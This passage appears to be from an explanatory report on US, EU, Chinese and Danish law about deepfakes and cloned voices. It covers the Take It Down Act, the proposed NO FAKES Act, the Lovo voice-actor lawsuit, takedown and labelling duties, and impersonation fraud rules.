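Consent to the creation of an image does not count as consent to its publication. The law uses a 2022 statute's definition of an intimate image, which requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's pictures of women in swimwear would fall outside it. The law covers only images, so a cloned voice reading a sexual script is not a digital forgery. It is unclear whether a visible "AI-generated" label takes a realistic picture out of the definition of a digital forgery, because a court could treat the label as part of the picture.

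James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports a sentence of 15 years. Most of that sentence probably reflects the two other crimes WHIO-TV lists in his guilty plea, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, because 15 years is far above the maximum for publishing a forgery.

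In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first domain seizure under the law. A judge found probable cause, which is a lower standard than proof of guilt. Italian police had reported the site to US authorities, who shared evidence with France, where police made an arrest in Nice.

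For other unauthorised copies, such as a fake song or advertisement, the main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. It would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes publicly available an unauthorised, highly realistic digital replica of their voice or appearance. A successful plaintiff would receive a fixed sum, or their actual loss plus the defendant's profits if that came to more.

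| Defendant | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company other than an online service | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

An online service that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays of a single clip, while one that had made a good-faith effort would owe $25,000 for the same clip.

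The NO FAKES Act is still not law. It was introduced in May 2026 for the fourth time in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

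In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding a similar right to the country's copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of themselves published without their consent, and protection would last until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would be exempt. The government planned for the right to take effect on 31 March 2026.

### What courts have decided about cloned voices

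Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI company Lovo in New York. They alleged that they had sold recordings to anonymous buyers who promised limited uses, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge decided which of their claims could go forward.

The judge allowed claims for breach of contract and claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws. The civil rights law restricts the commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice without written consent. The judge did not treat the clones themselves as copyright infringement, because copyright in a sound recording protects the recorded sounds and does not stop someone from imitating them, but allowed a claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings. The judge also dismissed the federal claims of false association and false advertising, and found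 the allegations about training not detailed enough as written.

This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It did not establish that Lovo had done what they alleged.

The Beijing Internet Court reached a final judgment on similar facts in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks, and a company that owned the copyright in the recordings supplied them for a text-to-speech product. The court held that China's protection of a person's voice extends to an AI voice if the public can identify the person from it. Owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the company permission to clone the actor's voice. The court awarded the actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

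In both cases the voice actors had agreed to make recordings. The courts treated permission to use a recording as separate from permission to generate new speech, but the New York actors' claims depended on state law and their contracts. A person in a state without a comparable law might have had a much weaker case.

### Failing to remove it

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These requirements apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' material, and to those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. Email services, broadband providers and most sites that choose their own content are exempt.

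The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, must send a signed written request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and gives contact details. A cropped repost is not an identical copy, so the victim may need to send another request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty to remove images on request and has opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which it says could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC's template letter states that staff have "reason to believe" a company is breaking the law, which is a suspicion rather than a finding. The alleged violation was the lack of a process for removal requests. A nudify service can comply with this part of the law by deleting images on request,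 even if it keeps producing them.

In September, the FTC asked victims to report platforms that miss the takedown deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

The removal duty is broader than the criminal offence. A prosecutor must show that an image of an adult does not concern a matter of public interest, but a person requesting removal does not have to. Platforms are legally protected when they remove an image in good faith, even if it later turns out to be lawful. The law contains no procedure for the uploader to object and no penalty for a false request. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore risks a large fine by keeping the image and very little by removing it.

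The NO FAKES bill would do more to protect uploaders. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a removal notice would owe at least $25,000, and uploaders could send a counter-notice. But the counter-notice would have to include a notarized signature and the uploader's contact details, which the service would pass on to the complainant. The service could then leave the material down or restore it after at least 14 days. An anonymous satirist whose clip mocks a candidate two weeks before an election could lose their anonymity and the chance to influence the vote.

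### Failing to label it

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, except in purely personal, non-professional use. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

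These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but the May agreement reportedly brought that deadline forward to 2 December 2026.

Since 1 September 2025, China has required synthetic material to carry both a label that people can see or hear, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears synthetic. These checks address the loss of records between companies more directly than the European rules do.

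Labelling an abusive image does not make it lawful. Under the NO FAKES bill, labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-generated would not be a defence.

### Using it to defraud

Fraud laws already cover scams that use cloned voices, because they apply whatever technology the fraudster uses. Under US federal law, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a financial institution, which is much longer than the terms for publishing a forged nude. These laws are difficult to enforce against voice scams because the caller is hard to find.

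The FTC's rule on impersonating governments and businesses has allowed the agency to seek civil penalties since April 2024. The rule covers a scammer who pretends to be a bank or a sheriff's office, but not one who pretends to be the victim's grandson. In September 2026 the agency asked for comments on whether to update the rule to deal with advertising systems that may spread impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America.

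The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the law on automated calls, so most such calls need the recipient's prior consent. It later fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million under federal telephone rules for calls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

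### Should people own their voice and face?

The NO FAKES bill would make control over digital replicas a property right. A person could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not take it. After death, it would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it every five years while the voice or likeness remained in public use, up to 70 years in total.

Its supporters want people to be able to refuse a copy or charge for it. Senator Chris Coons, in a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, said the protection should apply to "Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". S&P Global (2026) reports backing from Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms. The Lovo case supports part of their argument, because copyright did not protect the actors against imitation and they had to rely on state law. A national right would also help people harmed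 by replicas that are neither fraudulent nor sexual, such as a singer whose cloned voice is used to advertise a product she dislikes.

Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the committee vote, and Senator Alex Padilla pointed to the duties the bill would place on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The bill excludes satire, parody, commentary, scholarship and news reporting, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. But a court might apply these exclusions only after a platform has removed the material. A penalty for false notices deters some abuse, but it does little when a politician honestly but wrongly believes that a parody is illegal.

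The other main objection is that a property right lets studios ask actors to license their replicas, and a young actor who needs work may agree to poor terms. The bill limits licences for living adults to ten years and requires a signed document with a "reasonably specific" description of the uses. A child's licence can last at most five years, needs court approval and ends when the child turns 18. These limits do not apply where a collective bargaining agreement covers digital replicas. A replica made under a valid licence could also stay in use after the licence expires, within the licence's original terms.

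A right to one's own voice, like a service's list of blocked voices, may restrict people who sound alike. The bill protects a purely coincidental resemblance only if the person resembled is not publicly recognised or their voice has no commercial value. Someone whose own cloned voice happens to resemble a famous singer's could not use that protection, but the singer would still have to prove that that person knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the clone was an unauthorised replica.

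Much of the disagreement is about whether losing control of one's likeness is a harm in itself. If it is, laws against fraud and nonconsensual intimate images leave a gap that a likeness right would fill. If the harm is mainly deception, humiliation or lost income, narrower laws could address those harms with less risk to satire and news. Such laws would probably not help the singer in the unwanted advertisement unless they also covered commercial use, as New York's law does.

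### Anonymous users and downloadable models

The Take It Down Act lets a victim have an image removed but gives her no procedure for finding out who posted it, which she needs to know before she can sue them. Under the NO FAKES bill, she could ask a court clerk to order an online service to reveal what it knows about the user. The clerk would issue the order if the paperwork was complete, without a judge first weighing the claim. This would make cases easier to start, but it could also identify a lawful critic. The order would reveal little if the user had signed up with a false name and hidden their internet address.

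The NO FAKES bill would make distributors of downloadable models liable only for products designed or marketed mainly to copy specifically identified people without authorisation, or with little other commercial use. F5-TTS is a general tool that can copy almost anyone's voice from a short sample, so publishing it would probably be lawful. Someone who trained an add-on to imitate one singer and shared it without her permission would be liable. She could have the add-on removed from a website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

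The EU's marking duty applies to open-source generators too, but someone who runs one at home may evade it. Authorities then have to catch the user after publication, and that user may live in another country. In the CFAKE case, investigators from Italy, the United States and France had to cooperate to shut down one website and arrest one person.
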